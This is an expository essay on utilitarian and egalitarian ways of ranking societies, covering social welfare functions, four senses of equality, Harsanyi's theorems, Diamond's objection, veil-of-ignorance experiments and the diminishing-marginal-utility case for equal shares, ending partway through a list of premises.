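# Utilitarian and egalitarian social arrangements, and whether a utilitarian design can do without equality

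## Two kinds of society and four meanings of equality

Utilitarianism and egalitarianism are views about what makes one society better than another. Utilitarians add up how well everyone's life goes and rank societies by the sum. Egalitarians also care how people stand relative to one another, so they may prefer a society with a smaller sum if its members fare more alike. The two often agree on ordinary policy, because an extra thousand dollars usually helps a poor family more than a rich one. They disagree about societies where a larger sum comes with greater inequality, and about whether someone who aims at the largest sum needs a separate requirement of equality.

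People mean several things by a requirement of equality. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) pointed out that utilitarians are egalitarians of a kind, since they count everyone's interests equally, and that counting them equally is compatible with very unequal incomes and lives.

### Welfare and the rules that rank it

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Economists usually call it "utility", and the two words mean the same here. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Adler (2024), in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, sorts their theories into those that reduce it to experiences such as pleasure and pain, those that tie it to the satisfaction of preferences, and those that list goods worth having regardless of what a person feels or wants. A ranking of societies can use any of these theories as long as it makes sense to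 compare welfare between people. Without such comparisons, we can't add up people's welfare or identify the worst-off person.

In *Equality or Priority?*, a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit warned that figures for welfare suggest a precision that does not exist even in principle. He used each extra unit to mean a roughly equal benefit, so someone who rises from 9 to 10 gains about as much as someone who rises from 99 to 100. Money, by contrast, has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a resource adds less welfare than the one before. People also differ in their capacity for welfare, the amount of welfare they get from a given amount of resources.

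A social welfare function is a formula that combines individual welfare levels into one score for a society, with a higher score ranking as better. The simplest such formula is total welfare, the sum of everyone's welfare. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its objective, so the choice of formula can decide which society results.

Total utilitarianism ranks societies by the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism by that sum divided by the number of people. The two can disagree only when the societies differ in population size, which is held fixed in what follows unless stated otherwise.

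Egalitarians in Parfit's sense hold that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Someone who cared about nothing else would welcome levelling down, which makes a society more equal by worsening some lives and improving none. Few people hold this pure view, and most egalitarians want both more equality and more welfare. Parfit compares three societies: everyone at 150; half at 199 and half at 200; half at 101 and half at 200. The sums per pair of people are 300, 399 and 301, so a utilitarian ranks the equal society last. A pure egalitarian ranks it first, and Parfit thinks most people who hold both values would rank it in the middle, because they would accept a gap of one unit for 99 extra units of welfare but not a gap of 99 for one extra unit. He concedes that they have no principled way to decide how much welfare a given amount of equality is worth. A social welfare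 function simply stipulates this, which makes it useful for showing how much two people who both "care about the worse off" can still disagree.

### One choice under four formulas

In *The Equality Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) describe a choice between two societies of 1,000 people. In one, everyone has welfare 45. In the other, 500 people have welfare 80 and 500 have welfare 20. On their conversion to money, everyone in the equal society has $13,500, while half the people in the unequal society have $50,000 and half have $10,000. If each person at 80 is paired with a person at 20, a move from the unequal society to the equal one means that the better-off member of each pair loses 35 units of welfare and the worse-off member gains 25.

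Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the welfare of the n members. The utilitarian score is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The equal society scores 1,000 × 45 = 45,000. The unequal one scores 500 × 80 + 500 × 20 = 50,000, which is 5,000 more.

Maximin ranks societies by the welfare of their worst-off member:

min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ).

The equal society ranks higher under this rule because its minimum is 45 rather than 20. Writers often attribute the rule to the philosopher John Rawls, but Sen notes that Rawls applied it to what he called primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and the like), not to welfare. If everyone at 80 fell to 20, the minimum would still be 20, so maximin counts this levelling down as no loss. A refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, and it ranks the levelled society lower.

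Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of individual welfare levels:

w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ.

In *Lexitarianism*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa mention the product rule alongside the utilitarian and Rawlsian rules as a familiar way to aggregate. A product increases when its factors are larger or, for a given total, more equal. Each pair contributes 45 × 45 = 2,025 in the equal society and 80 × 20 = 1,600 in the unequal one. Both societies contain 500 such pairs, so the equal society has the larger product overall.

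Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, the worse off the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives its score as

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is a function that always rises but rises ever more slowly. The square root is one such function. Since √45 = 3√5, √80 = 4√5 and √20 = 2√5, each pair scores 6√5, about 13.42, in both societies, and the rule is exactly indifferent. The worse-off member's climb from 20 to 45 adds √5 to the score, and the better-off member's fall from 80 to 45 takes √5 away. Under this rule 25 units low on the scale are worth exactly 35 units higher up.

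| Rule | Everyone at 45 | Half at 80, half at 20 | Higher score | Equal level that would tie with 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 45,000 | 50,000 | Unequal | 50 |
| Sum of square roots | about 6,708 | about 6,708 | Neither | 45 |
| Nash welfare, per pair | 2,025 | 1,600 | Equal | 40 |
| Maximin | 45 | 20 | Equal | 20 |

The last column gives the welfare level at which a society of equals would be exactly as good as the 80/20 society under each rule. The gap between that level and the unequal society's average of 50 is the most welfare per head that a follower of the rule would give up to remove the inequality. A utilitarian would give up nothing, someone who adds square roots of welfare would give up 5 units, someone who uses Nash welfare 10, and someone who uses maximin 30.

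Prioritarian rules differ in how much extra weight they give the worse off, so they can disagree about which society is better. If g is the power ¾ instead of the square root, a pair scores about 34.7 in the equal society and 36.2 in the unequal one, so the unequal society wins even though the rule still gives extra weight to the worse off. Nash welfare is also a prioritarian rule when welfare levels are positive, because ranking by a product is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms. It gives the worse off more extra weight than the square root rule does, because the logarithm flattens faster. Adler places the whole family between the sum, which it approaches as g straightens, and leximin, which it approaches as g bends more sharply.

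Maximin fits poorly with the other three rules. If the unequal society is changed to 999 people at 1,000 and one person at 44, maximin still ranks it below a society with everyone at 45, though the other three rules now all favour it by a wide margin. Sen's complaint that leximin ignores how much people stand to gain or lose, and how many of them there are, also applies to maximin.

Egalitarians and prioritarians give different reasons for their rankings, but the rankings can coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that one can rewrite a prioritarian score as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality without changing the order of the societies. Under the square-root rule, the penalty on the 80/20 society is 5,000, exactly its lead in total welfare.

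The tie depends on where the welfare scale's zero is set. Adding 50 to every number leaves all the gains and losses unchanged, but the choice is now between everyone at 95 and a split of 130 and 70. The sum and maximin give the same verdicts as before. The square-root rule now favours the unequal society (about 19.77 a pair to 19.49), and so does Nash welfare (9,100 to 9,025). Rules of this kind need a true zero, a level at which a life contains no welfare, as well as a unit. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, list this among the choices a prioritarian has to make, since the standard version of the formula needs a ratio scale, one on which "twice as well off" means something.

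### What "the equality requirement" can mean

Parfit begins his lecture by setting aside equal rights, the equal weighing of interests and equality before the law, because his subject is whether people are equally well off. That is reasonable for his purpose, but anyone proposing to drop equality from a social design needs to consider all four meanings, because dropping each one is a different proposal.

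Equal weight is the rule that a unit of welfare counts the same in the total whoever has it. It constrains how societies are ranked and does not guarantee anyone a particular standard of living. It is stricter than impartiality. All four formulas are impartial, since they give the same score if two people swap places, but only the sum counts a unit the same at 20 as at 80. Equal weight can hold without the other three kinds of equality, as when a planner counts every unit alike, finds the total largest when rich and contented landlords command poor and miserable labourers, and arranges things that way. A planner who drops equal weight discounts somebody's welfare, so the resulting score is no longer total welfare. If the planner ignored the lower 500 people altogether, the unequal society would score 40,000 to the equal one's 22,500, and pushing the lower half from 20 down to zero would not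 change the unequal society's score.

Equal resources means equal shares of income, wealth or other means to welfare. A society can have this without the other three kinds of equality. For example, a state might pay everyone the same income while nobles command the commoners and live better for it, and the ruling council counts a noble's welfare twice. Ronald Dworkin defines equal resources as an "envy-free" distribution, a definition that Elizabeth Anderson quotes in *What Is the Point of Equality?* in order to attack it. For a utilitarian, equal shares are at most a means to greater total welfare, though diminishing marginal utility often makes them an effective one. Abandoning them would not change the utilitarian's objective, and how it would affect total welfare is an empirical question.

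Equal welfare means that everyone's life goes equally well. It can exist without the other three kinds of equality. Suppose servants earn a tenth of their masters' income and take their orders, and the state's council counts a master's welfare twice. If the servants have such sunny temperaments that their lives go just as well as their masters', welfare is still equal. Dropping the requirement of equal welfare means choosing between societies by total welfare. Utilitarians already do this, but someone who ranks societies by Nash welfare would switch from the equal society to the 80/20 one.

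These three are easy to confuse because they coincide in one simple case. Sen imagines a cake of fixed size and people who all get the same welfare from the same slice, with diminishing returns. Equal slices are then required for the largest total welfare, and they also produce equal welfare. He calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since it vanishes as soon as people differ. *Freer than Others*, in the London Review of Books, retells Sen's example that the same food does not nourish everyone equally, because people differ in body weight, age and health. In Sen's harder case, a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as someone else does. Dividing a fixed income between the two to maximise total welfare gives the disabled person the smaller share, whereas equal resources would give both the same share and equal welfare would give the disabled person more.

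Equal standing is the absence of relations in which some people command, own or look down on others. A society can have it without the other three kinds of equality. Its citizens could be free, with none commanding or despising another, yet differ in income and happiness, and its health service could count a unit of welfare for more when it goes to the sick. Anderson defends a conception of this kind in *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the American Social Science Research Council. She argues that movements against inequality have mostly fought three kinds of hierarchy. In hierarchies of power, superiors give orders that inferiors cannot challenge. In hierarchies of esteem, superiors hold inferiors in contempt. In hierarchies of attention, third parties give the interests of inferiors little or no thought. The hierarchy of attention overlaps with unequal weight, while those of power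 and esteem are separate from it. In Anderson's view, racially segregated schools with identical budgets would still have been unequal, because segregation was meant to stigmatise black people.

Dropping equal standing permits such relations, and a list of welfare levels does not show whether they exist. Parfit describes a divided world whose two halves, at welfare levels of 100 and 200, have never heard of each other because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. The 80/20 society could be like that, with no one above anyone else in standing, or the 500 people at 80 could own the 500 at 20. All four formulas give both cases the same score.

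## Equal weight: why each person counts once in the total

A utilitarian who compares societies by total welfare already accepts one kind of equality, because each unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total, whoever has it. John Stuart Mill attributed the slogan for this rule, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who popularized utilitarianism. The utilitarians who adopted the slogan meant something narrower than a demand for equal treatment.

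### Bentham's dictum

Bentham's published works do not contain the exact words "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". According to Guidi's paper of that title, the nearest match is in a treatise on judicial evidence that the young Mill edited. Bentham had worked out the idea earlier, in a French manuscript from the start of the Revolution. There he imagined a benevolent being, superior to humans and with no personal stake in any of them, who would be equally pleased to add a given amount of happiness to anyone's life and would value larger amounts proportionally more. On this view, if a loaf of bread would give one person ten units of welfare and another person five, the first has twice the claim to it.

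Bentham then asked what to do if people differ in their capacity for happiness. He thought nobody could measure such differences, and he proposed that legislators assume equal capacities, since this would be at least as close to the truth as any other general assumption. Equal capacity is a claim about what people are like, separate from equal weight. If it is false, as the economist Francis Edgeworth later argued, a legislator could still count every unit of happiness once but would hand out the loaves differently.

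Mill treated the dictum as a commentary on the principle of utility. Herbert Spencer had objected that the principle presupposes that everybody has an equal right to happiness, and so cannot be the foundation of morality. Mill answered that it presupposes only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever feels them, and that this is the principle of utility itself. He was right about the arithmetic, since counting one person's units twice does not give the sum. But his answer gives a sceptic no reason to care about the sum. Mill also wanted to take account of the kind of pleasure, because he held that people who know both the pleasures of the intellect and lower ones would not trade the first for any quantity of the second. Someone with more access to the higher pleasures might then matter more in a planner's decisions. Guidi considers it unsettled whether this is consistent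 with impartiality.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick used the dictum differently, to choose between distributions with the same total welfare, which the utilitarian formula does not rank. A society where everyone has welfare 50 ties with one of the same size where half the people have 80 and half have 20. Sidgwick broke such ties in favour of equality because he thought it reasonable to treat people alike when there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. Exact ties would be rare if anyone could measure welfare exactly, but estimates are so rough that planners will often be unable to tell which total is larger. On this reading, the dictum expresses a weak preference for equal welfare, which never overrides a visible difference in the total.

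Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick read Bentham's dictum differently. In a passage quoted in Ben-David's *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, he wrote that the dictum only makes "the conception of the ultimate end precise" and does not directly prescribe rules of conduct. People may favour their families and friends, for instance, if the general happiness is greater when everyone does so. Here, "equal weight" has this second meaning.

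### What counting equally leaves open

Equal weight alone determines very little about what each person ends up with. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer illustrated this with two cases in *Why Care About Equality?*, a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, written when he still counted satisfied preferences rather than pleasures. In one, markets raise everyone's welfare by giving people incentives to produce better and cheaper goods, and the poor want prosperity more than they want to match anyone else's income. In that case, equal consideration for the poor means allowing the talented to become rich.

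In the other case, people are either plebeians, who have a few preferences that are easy to satisfy, or patricians, who have many passionate preferences that are harder to satisfy. If the difference is genetic and unalterable, equal consideration means giving more resources to the patricians, even though the plebeians' preferences are not discounted. Singer does not think humanity divides in this way. Since nobody can reliably compare how intensely people want things, he would base public policy on the assumption of equal capacities, much as Bentham did.

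Equal weight does not settle political rights either. Guidi shows that Bentham derived one vote each from equal weight only by also assuming that people are equally good at judging what will make them happy. Bentham then discussed exceptions for children, the insane and, with some hesitation, women. Mill also accepted equal weight but proposed giving some people more than one vote. Bentham wanted legislators to protect the existing distribution of property, even a very unequal one, because he thought insecurity would destroy more happiness than equality could create. In a passage that Ben-David quotes, he wrote that when security and equality conflict, "equality should give way".

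The rule does exclude indifference to anyone's welfare. Singer points out that slavery was still legal in the British colonies when Bentham first suggested that an African's pains should count as much as an English person's. The rule's scope depends on who belongs to "everybody". Sidgwick included every creature that feels pleasure and pain. He also included future people, since the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Singer applies the rule to hens in wire cages, whose misery makes eggs a few cents cheaper. He thinks people can accept that bargain only by giving the hens' interests no weight.

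### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this explains why anyone should add up welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that the leading utilitarians before the 1950s took adding for granted. Meanwhile, economists had lost confidence in it, and some had replaced the sum with a social welfare function that could take whatever form a person's values suggested. The economist John Harsanyi described this situation at the start of his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He then showed that three premises, none of which mentions adding, together imply that welfare should be added up.

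The first premise is that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. The theory has four axioms about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A person can compare any two prospects (completeness). If she ranks prospect A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity).

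Someone who satisfies these axioms behaves as if she attached a number to each outcome and preferred the prospect with the higher expected number. We can find these numbers by setting her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. If she is indifferent between a week in the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the week has a utility of 0.7.

Harsanyi's second premise is that society's ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms. The third is that if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too, reflecting the idea that society has no interests beyond those of its members. This premise allows someone's weight to be zero or negative. A stronger version rules that out by adding that society prefers a prospect if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

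A case with two people shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob each have a best outcome with utility 1 and a worst with utility 0. Let society's score be 0 when both get their worst, 1 when both get their best, A when Ann gets her best and Bob his worst, and B when Bob gets his best and Ann her worst. Let S be the unknown score of an outcome that gives Ann utility u and Bob utility v.

Suppose Ann gets her part of this outcome while Bob gets his worst. Ann is indifferent between that and a gamble that gives her her best outcome with probability u and her worst otherwise. Bob gets his worst either way, so he is indifferent too. By the third premise, society is also indifferent, so the score must be u × A. By the same reasoning, the score is v × B if Bob gets his part while Ann gets her worst.

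Next compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann and Bob their parts together and tails gives both their worst. In the other, heads gives Ann her part and Bob his worst, and tails does the reverse. Each person has the same half chance of the same thing in both tosses, so each is indifferent, and so is society. Hence

½ × S + ½ × 0 = ½ × (u × A) + ½ × (v × B),

which means that S = A × u + B × v. The score is a weighted sum of the two utilities, and the argument extends to any number of people. It assumes that Ann's and Bob's outcomes can occur in any combination, which Harsanyi did not state until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this harmless, because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely possible.

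An egalitarian should object to the argument at the step involving the two coin tosses. If the good result is a life at 80 and the bad one a life at 20, the first toss leaves Ann and Bob both at 80 or both at 20, while the second leaves one at 80 and the other at 20. An egalitarian will prefer the first toss because it guarantees equality, although it improves nobody's prospects. Some philosophers therefore accept the stronger form of the third premise when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

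That has a drawback. A textbook chapter, *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, retells a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare in which six people lie inside suitcases, one on a footbridge and five on the railway track below. A train will kill the five unless someone topples the suitcase on the bridge, in which case the train kills that one person and stops. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so none of the six knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase raises everyone's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Most people find it hard to reject a choice that all six would want, which supports the stronger version of the premise. But the case does not test the egalitarian's complaint directly, because toppling the suitcase improves everyone's chances, while the two coin tosses offer everyone exactly the same chances.

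The three premises allow the weights A and B to differ. A society that counts Ann's utility twice as heavily as Bob's satisfies all three. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* likens the result to an election in which everyone votes but some votes count for more. To rule out unequal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose for now that utility is the same as welfare. With Ann at 80, Bob at 20 and weights of 2 and 1, the score is 180, and it drops to 120 when they swap places. Impartiality requires the two scores to be equal, so the weights must be equal. Unlike the other three premises, impartiality requires comparing Ann's welfare with Bob's.

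### Choosing units is choosing weights

The utilities in the theorem come from each person's own choices between gambles, and those choices do not fix a unit of utility. If a set of numbers describes Bob's preferences, the same numbers doubled describe them equally well.

| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Bob's utility, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 8 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
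| Library | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

The park wins on the first scale and the library on the second. Bob's preferences are the same throughout, including his preferences about gambles. Doubling his numbers has the same effect as leaving them alone and giving him twice Ann's weight, so a planner who claims to weigh Ann and Bob equally has said nothing definite until she explains what makes a unit for Ann as large as a unit for Bob. (Adding a constant to everything in Bob's column would do no harm, because it would raise both sums by the same amount.)

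A simple convention sets everyone's worst possible outcome at 0 and their best at 1. This gives someone whose life could vary only from dull to pleasant the same range as someone whose life could vary from agony to bliss, which understates the second person's suffering for no good reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several ways of measuring welfare that don't rely on preferences about gambles, but each requires its own assumption. Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition it would take to match the value of helping one person in another, but this assumes that the value of helping a group is a sum, which is what Harsanyi wanted to prove. Asking how many years in a mediocre state are worth one year in a good state rules out diminishing returns to a longer life. More awkwardly, counting the smallest increments of pleasure a person can notice implies that people with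 finer discrimination gain more welfare from the same rise in income.

Harsanyi fell back on an analogy with probability. A rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when the evidence doesn't determine them, and an impartial planner must likewise act as if she compared people's welfare. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't help the planner choose between the park and the library, because she could justify either choice with some comparison of their welfare. She needs independent grounds for thinking that Bob's 6 is a bigger difference in welfare than Ann's 4, such as what they each do, say and give up for the library, or Bentham's working assumption that people are much alike.

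### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked Harsanyi's second premise. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine that can't be divided. Whoever gets it will have a welfare level of 10, and the other will have 0. The total is 10 either way, so society is indifferent between the two outcomes. By the independence axiom, it must also be indifferent between giving the medicine to Ann and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

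Bentham considered the opposite case, a burden that officials cannot divide and so assign by lot. In a passage from his *Rationale of Reward* quoted by Ben-David, he granted that the lottery removes the "mischiefs of partiality and injustice" but noted that it does not reduce the loser's suffering. His remark suggests a first reply to Diamond. An open lottery keeps people from suspecting favouritism and prevents officials from selling a favourable decision. If we count these effects, the coin toss may well produce the larger total. But Diamond could ask us to assume that these effects are absent, and many people would still want the coin toss.

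A second reply describes the outcomes more fully. "Bob gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Bob gets it because an official picked him" are different outcomes, and expected utility theory allows society to rank the first higher. But if the unfairness makes no difference to Ann or Bob, the two outcomes are equally good for everyone, and Harsanyi's third premise then requires society to be indifferent between them. The reply therefore works only if being denied a fair chance is bad for Ann herself, apart from the loss of the medicine. That is plausible for many people, but less so for a patient who never learns how the official chose.

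Diamond's preference also needs careful wording. Suppose society would rather toss a coin than give the medicine directly to either Ann or Bob, and the coin comes up for Bob. Society must now choose between giving him the medicine and tossing again. Tossing again still seems better, so Bob never gets the medicine. Society could stop tossing on the grounds that Ann has already had her chance, but that treats the earlier toss as part of the outcome and so adopts the second reply.

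Equal weight survives either way, since Diamond's case gives Ann's ten units exactly the same importance as Bob's.

### Whether the theorem's utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which the economist John Weymark later developed. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences between gambles or, in the version Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, how good a gamble is for a person. They need not measure how much welfare someone has. If everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, a society that satisfies impartiality and all of Harsanyi's premises ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of welfare. This prioritarian ranking treats everyone having 45 as equally good as half the people having 80 and the other half 20. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism without the further claim that utility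 rises in a straight line with welfare.

The theorem still links the right attitude to risk within one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives, which people usually treat separately. If an even chance of 80 or 20 is worth a sure 45 to a person, the square-root rule follows for society, and if it is worth a sure 50, the straight sum follows. A prioritarian may want to separate the two attitudes, saying that a person does best to maximise her expected welfare while society should give extra weight to the worse off. She then faces the kind of objection that *Arguments for Utilitarianism* raises against most rivals of utilitarianism. If everyone is offered a choice between a sure 46 and an even chance of 80 or 20, the gamble has an expected value of 50, so by her own account it is better for each person. Yet her social ranking favours the sure 46, because its average square root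 is about 6.78, compared with 6.71 for the gamble.

To complete the case for the sum, a utilitarian needs to show that neutrality about risk is correct. Neutrality is less attractive than it sounds, since it means that someone with a life at 50 should be indifferent to staking it on a coin toss between 100 and 0. One argument for it is that the theorem with impartiality requires everybody to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality is the only candidate that does not look arbitrary. A bolder reply is that welfare has no natural unit until we choose one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow an analogy from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who compares welfare to the size of boxes in a warehouse. We can see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to side, face or volume. If amounts of welfare are similarly unsettled, we may define them by people's gambles, as John Broome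 has suggested, and risk neutrality is then true by definition. This saves the sum but makes it somewhat less interesting, because the prioritarian's ranking of societies is still available under another description, and the disagreement is now about how much risk it is reasonable to take with a life.

### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

Harsanyi had a second argument, which he first published in 1953. He imagined a rational and sympathetic observer with an equal chance of occupying anyone's place in society, complete with that person's tastes. What the observer would prefer is what is morally better. In a society of n people each place has probability 1/n, so the expected utility is

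(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is average utility. With a fixed population this ranks societies in the same order as the total. If utility is welfare, the observer values a society split between 80 and 20 at 50 and a society with everyone at 45 at 45, and picks the unequal one.

The observer's equal chances of becoming each person are an ethical postulate, although Harsanyi claimed, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, that this result needs no "additional ethical postulates". An observer with a two-thirds chance of becoming Ann and a one-third chance of becoming Bob would be just as rational and would weigh Ann's utility twice as heavily as Bob's, so equal weight is the natural choice only for someone who already wants to be impartial.

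John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but drew a different conclusion from it. In what he called the original position, people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and aims. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list three ways Rawls departs from Harsanyi. His choosers consider representative members of social classes rather than each individual, they may not use probabilities, and they choose by maximin, which judges each arrangement only by its worst position.

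Rawls thought that people who know nothing about the odds should not assume they are equal. He added that such people would care relatively little about gains above a decent minimum, and that other principles might leave some of them in intolerable positions. Harsanyi replied that anyone who followed maximin would never cross a road, because the worst possible outcome is death. Rawls answered that he recommended maximin only for choosing a society's basic structure, a choice nobody gets to make again.

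Harsanyi has the better of the exchange about probabilities. The veil is an invention, and its inventor may stipulate equal chances if the purpose is to give everyone equal consideration. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk go so far as to call Rawls's reason for banning them spurious. Rawls has a stronger position on caution, because equal chances alone do not tell the observer how much risk to take. An observer who would give up an even gamble on 80 or 20 for nothing less than a sure 50 is a utilitarian, and the less she would settle for, the closer she comes to maximin. (Rawls also held that the sum neglects the separateness of persons, an objection that does not depend on the veil.)

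*Arguments for Utilitarianism* concedes that the veil of ignorance covers only the beings whose places the chooser might occupy, and may leave out future generations. If it leaves anyone out, equal weight for "everybody" needs another justification.

### What people choose behind a veil

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began asking groups of five student volunteers to choose among four rules for distributing income: make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's rule), make the average as high as possible, raise the average subject to a guaranteed floor, or raise the average subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Each group tried to agree unanimously on one rule. The experimenters then used it to select an income distribution, assigned each student at random to a place in it and paid them accordingly. In the results collected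 in *Choosing Justice* (1992), more than three-quarters of the groups chose the average with a floor, about one in eight chose the plain average, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the experiment with Polish students, and the average with a floor was again the most popular choice.

These results are evidence against maximin as a prediction of what people choose. They weaken utilitarianism less than they seem to, because the students were dividing money. A utilitarian who thinks an extra dollar does more for a poor person could vote for the floor and expect it to raise total welfare.

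Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, used a similar idea to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In the main game, members of a group harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. Participants chose between an AI assistant that would help where it could add most to the group's harvest, usually in the dense fields, and one that would help the worst-off. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which field they had. They chose help for the worst-off more often than those who knew, mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics accounted for the difference, which is evidence against the idea that people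 behind a veil are only protecting themselves in case they turn out to be badly off.

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported a result that seems to point the other way. Their seven experiments had 6,261 participants, who first asked themselves what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Afterwards they more often chose to save the larger number in a medical dilemma, and to give to the more effective of two charities. The two sets of results may be compatible. When each person has a life at stake, saving more people gives anyone behind the veil the best chance of surviving, and prior disadvantage hardly matters. In the harvesting game, the people the assistant could help most productively were already ahead. The veil seems to make people more impartial, and what they then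 choose depends on the options. None of these experiments asked participants to choose between distributions of welfare as such, so they cannot show whether people would accept total welfare as the standard.

### Whether a design with unequal weights is still utilitarian

Suppose a planner counts Ann's welfare twice and Bob's once. A policy that gives Ann 10 units and takes 19 from Bob raises her weighted total by one, because Ann's gain counts as 20, but it lowers total welfare by nine. The planner will accept any loss to Bob that is less than double Ann's gain. Her ranking may satisfy all three of Harsanyi's original premises, and some writers would call it weighted utilitarianism. But it doesn't rank policies by total welfare, and she can't defend the weights by pointing to a larger total, because they change her choice only when they lead her to a smaller one.

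Several practices look like unequal weighting but can be consistent with equal weight. If Bob's scale has units half the size of Ann's, halving his numbers corrects the measurement. A hospital that vaccinates its nurses first may be counting the benefit to the patients they will treat. Someone who spends more on her own children than on strangers may be following a rule that makes people happier overall.

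Malicious pleasures are a harder case. Guidi notes that Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences from his social welfare function, so a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty would not count. This exclusion applies to everyone alike and gives no person less weight than another. But if the sadist really gains ten units of welfare, a sum that omits those units is not the total. A strict utilitarian has to count them and condemn the cruelty because the victim loses more.

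## Equal resources: when the largest total requires equal shares

In the example from MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, the unequal society has more total welfare than the equal one, but it also has more than twice as much money. Half its members have $50,000 and half have $10,000, so if they could share the money equally without losing any, each would have $30,000. On the example's own scale, $13,500 gives a person 45 units of welfare and $50,000 gives 80. Because each extra dollar adds less welfare than the last, $30,000 must give more than 60, well above the unequal society's average of 50. A utilitarian, who counts every unit of welfare equally, would therefore want equal shares if they cost nothing. In practice, her choice depends on what equal shares cost and how much people differ.

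### The classical argument

In Sen's cake example, equal slices gave the largest total welfare. To see why, suppose a planner divides a fixed stock among people who each get welfare u(x) from x units. Marginal utility, written u′(x), is the extra welfare per unit from a very small addition to x, and it falls as x rises. If Ann has more than Bob, moving a little from her to him raises the total, because she loses less welfare than he gains. The planner can improve any unequal division this way, so only equal shares can give the largest total.

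If people get different amounts of welfare from the same resources, the planner should move resources until marginal utility is the same for everyone, which will usually make the shares unequal.

A common choice for u is the natural logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli used in 1738. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of welfare, and marginal utility is 1/x. With 100 units to divide, the totals are:

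| Ann's and Bob's shares | Total welfare | Most that can go missing from a small transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 7.82 | nothing |
| 60 and 40 | 7.78 | one third |
| 75 and 25 | 7.54 | two thirds |
| 90 and 10 | 6.80 | eight ninths |

When Ann has 90 and Bob has 10, the next small unit is worth 1/90 to Ann and 1/10 to Bob, nine times as much. A small transfer from Ann to Bob raises total utility as long as less than eight ninths of it is lost on the way. The economist Arthur Okun compared this kind of redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket.

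As the shares converge, the share of a transfer that can be lost without lowering total welfare shrinks. Suppose half of every transfer is lost. The planner should take 35 units from Ann, which leaves her with 55 and Bob with 27.5. The planner should stop there because Ann has twice as much as Bob, so a unit does him twice as much good as it does her, but only half of it reaches him. Total welfare has risen from 6.80 to 7.32, even though only 82.5 of the 100 units remain.

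### Which premises hold

Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, and Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, give slightly different lists of what the argument assumes. Together they come to this:

1. The size of the stock does not depend on how people divide it.
2. It makes sense to compare and add different people's welfare.
3. Income has diminishing marginal utility.
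4. Everyone gets the same welfare from the same income.
5. A person's welfare depends on her own income and nobody else's.
6. Other sources of happiness do not change what money is worth to her.

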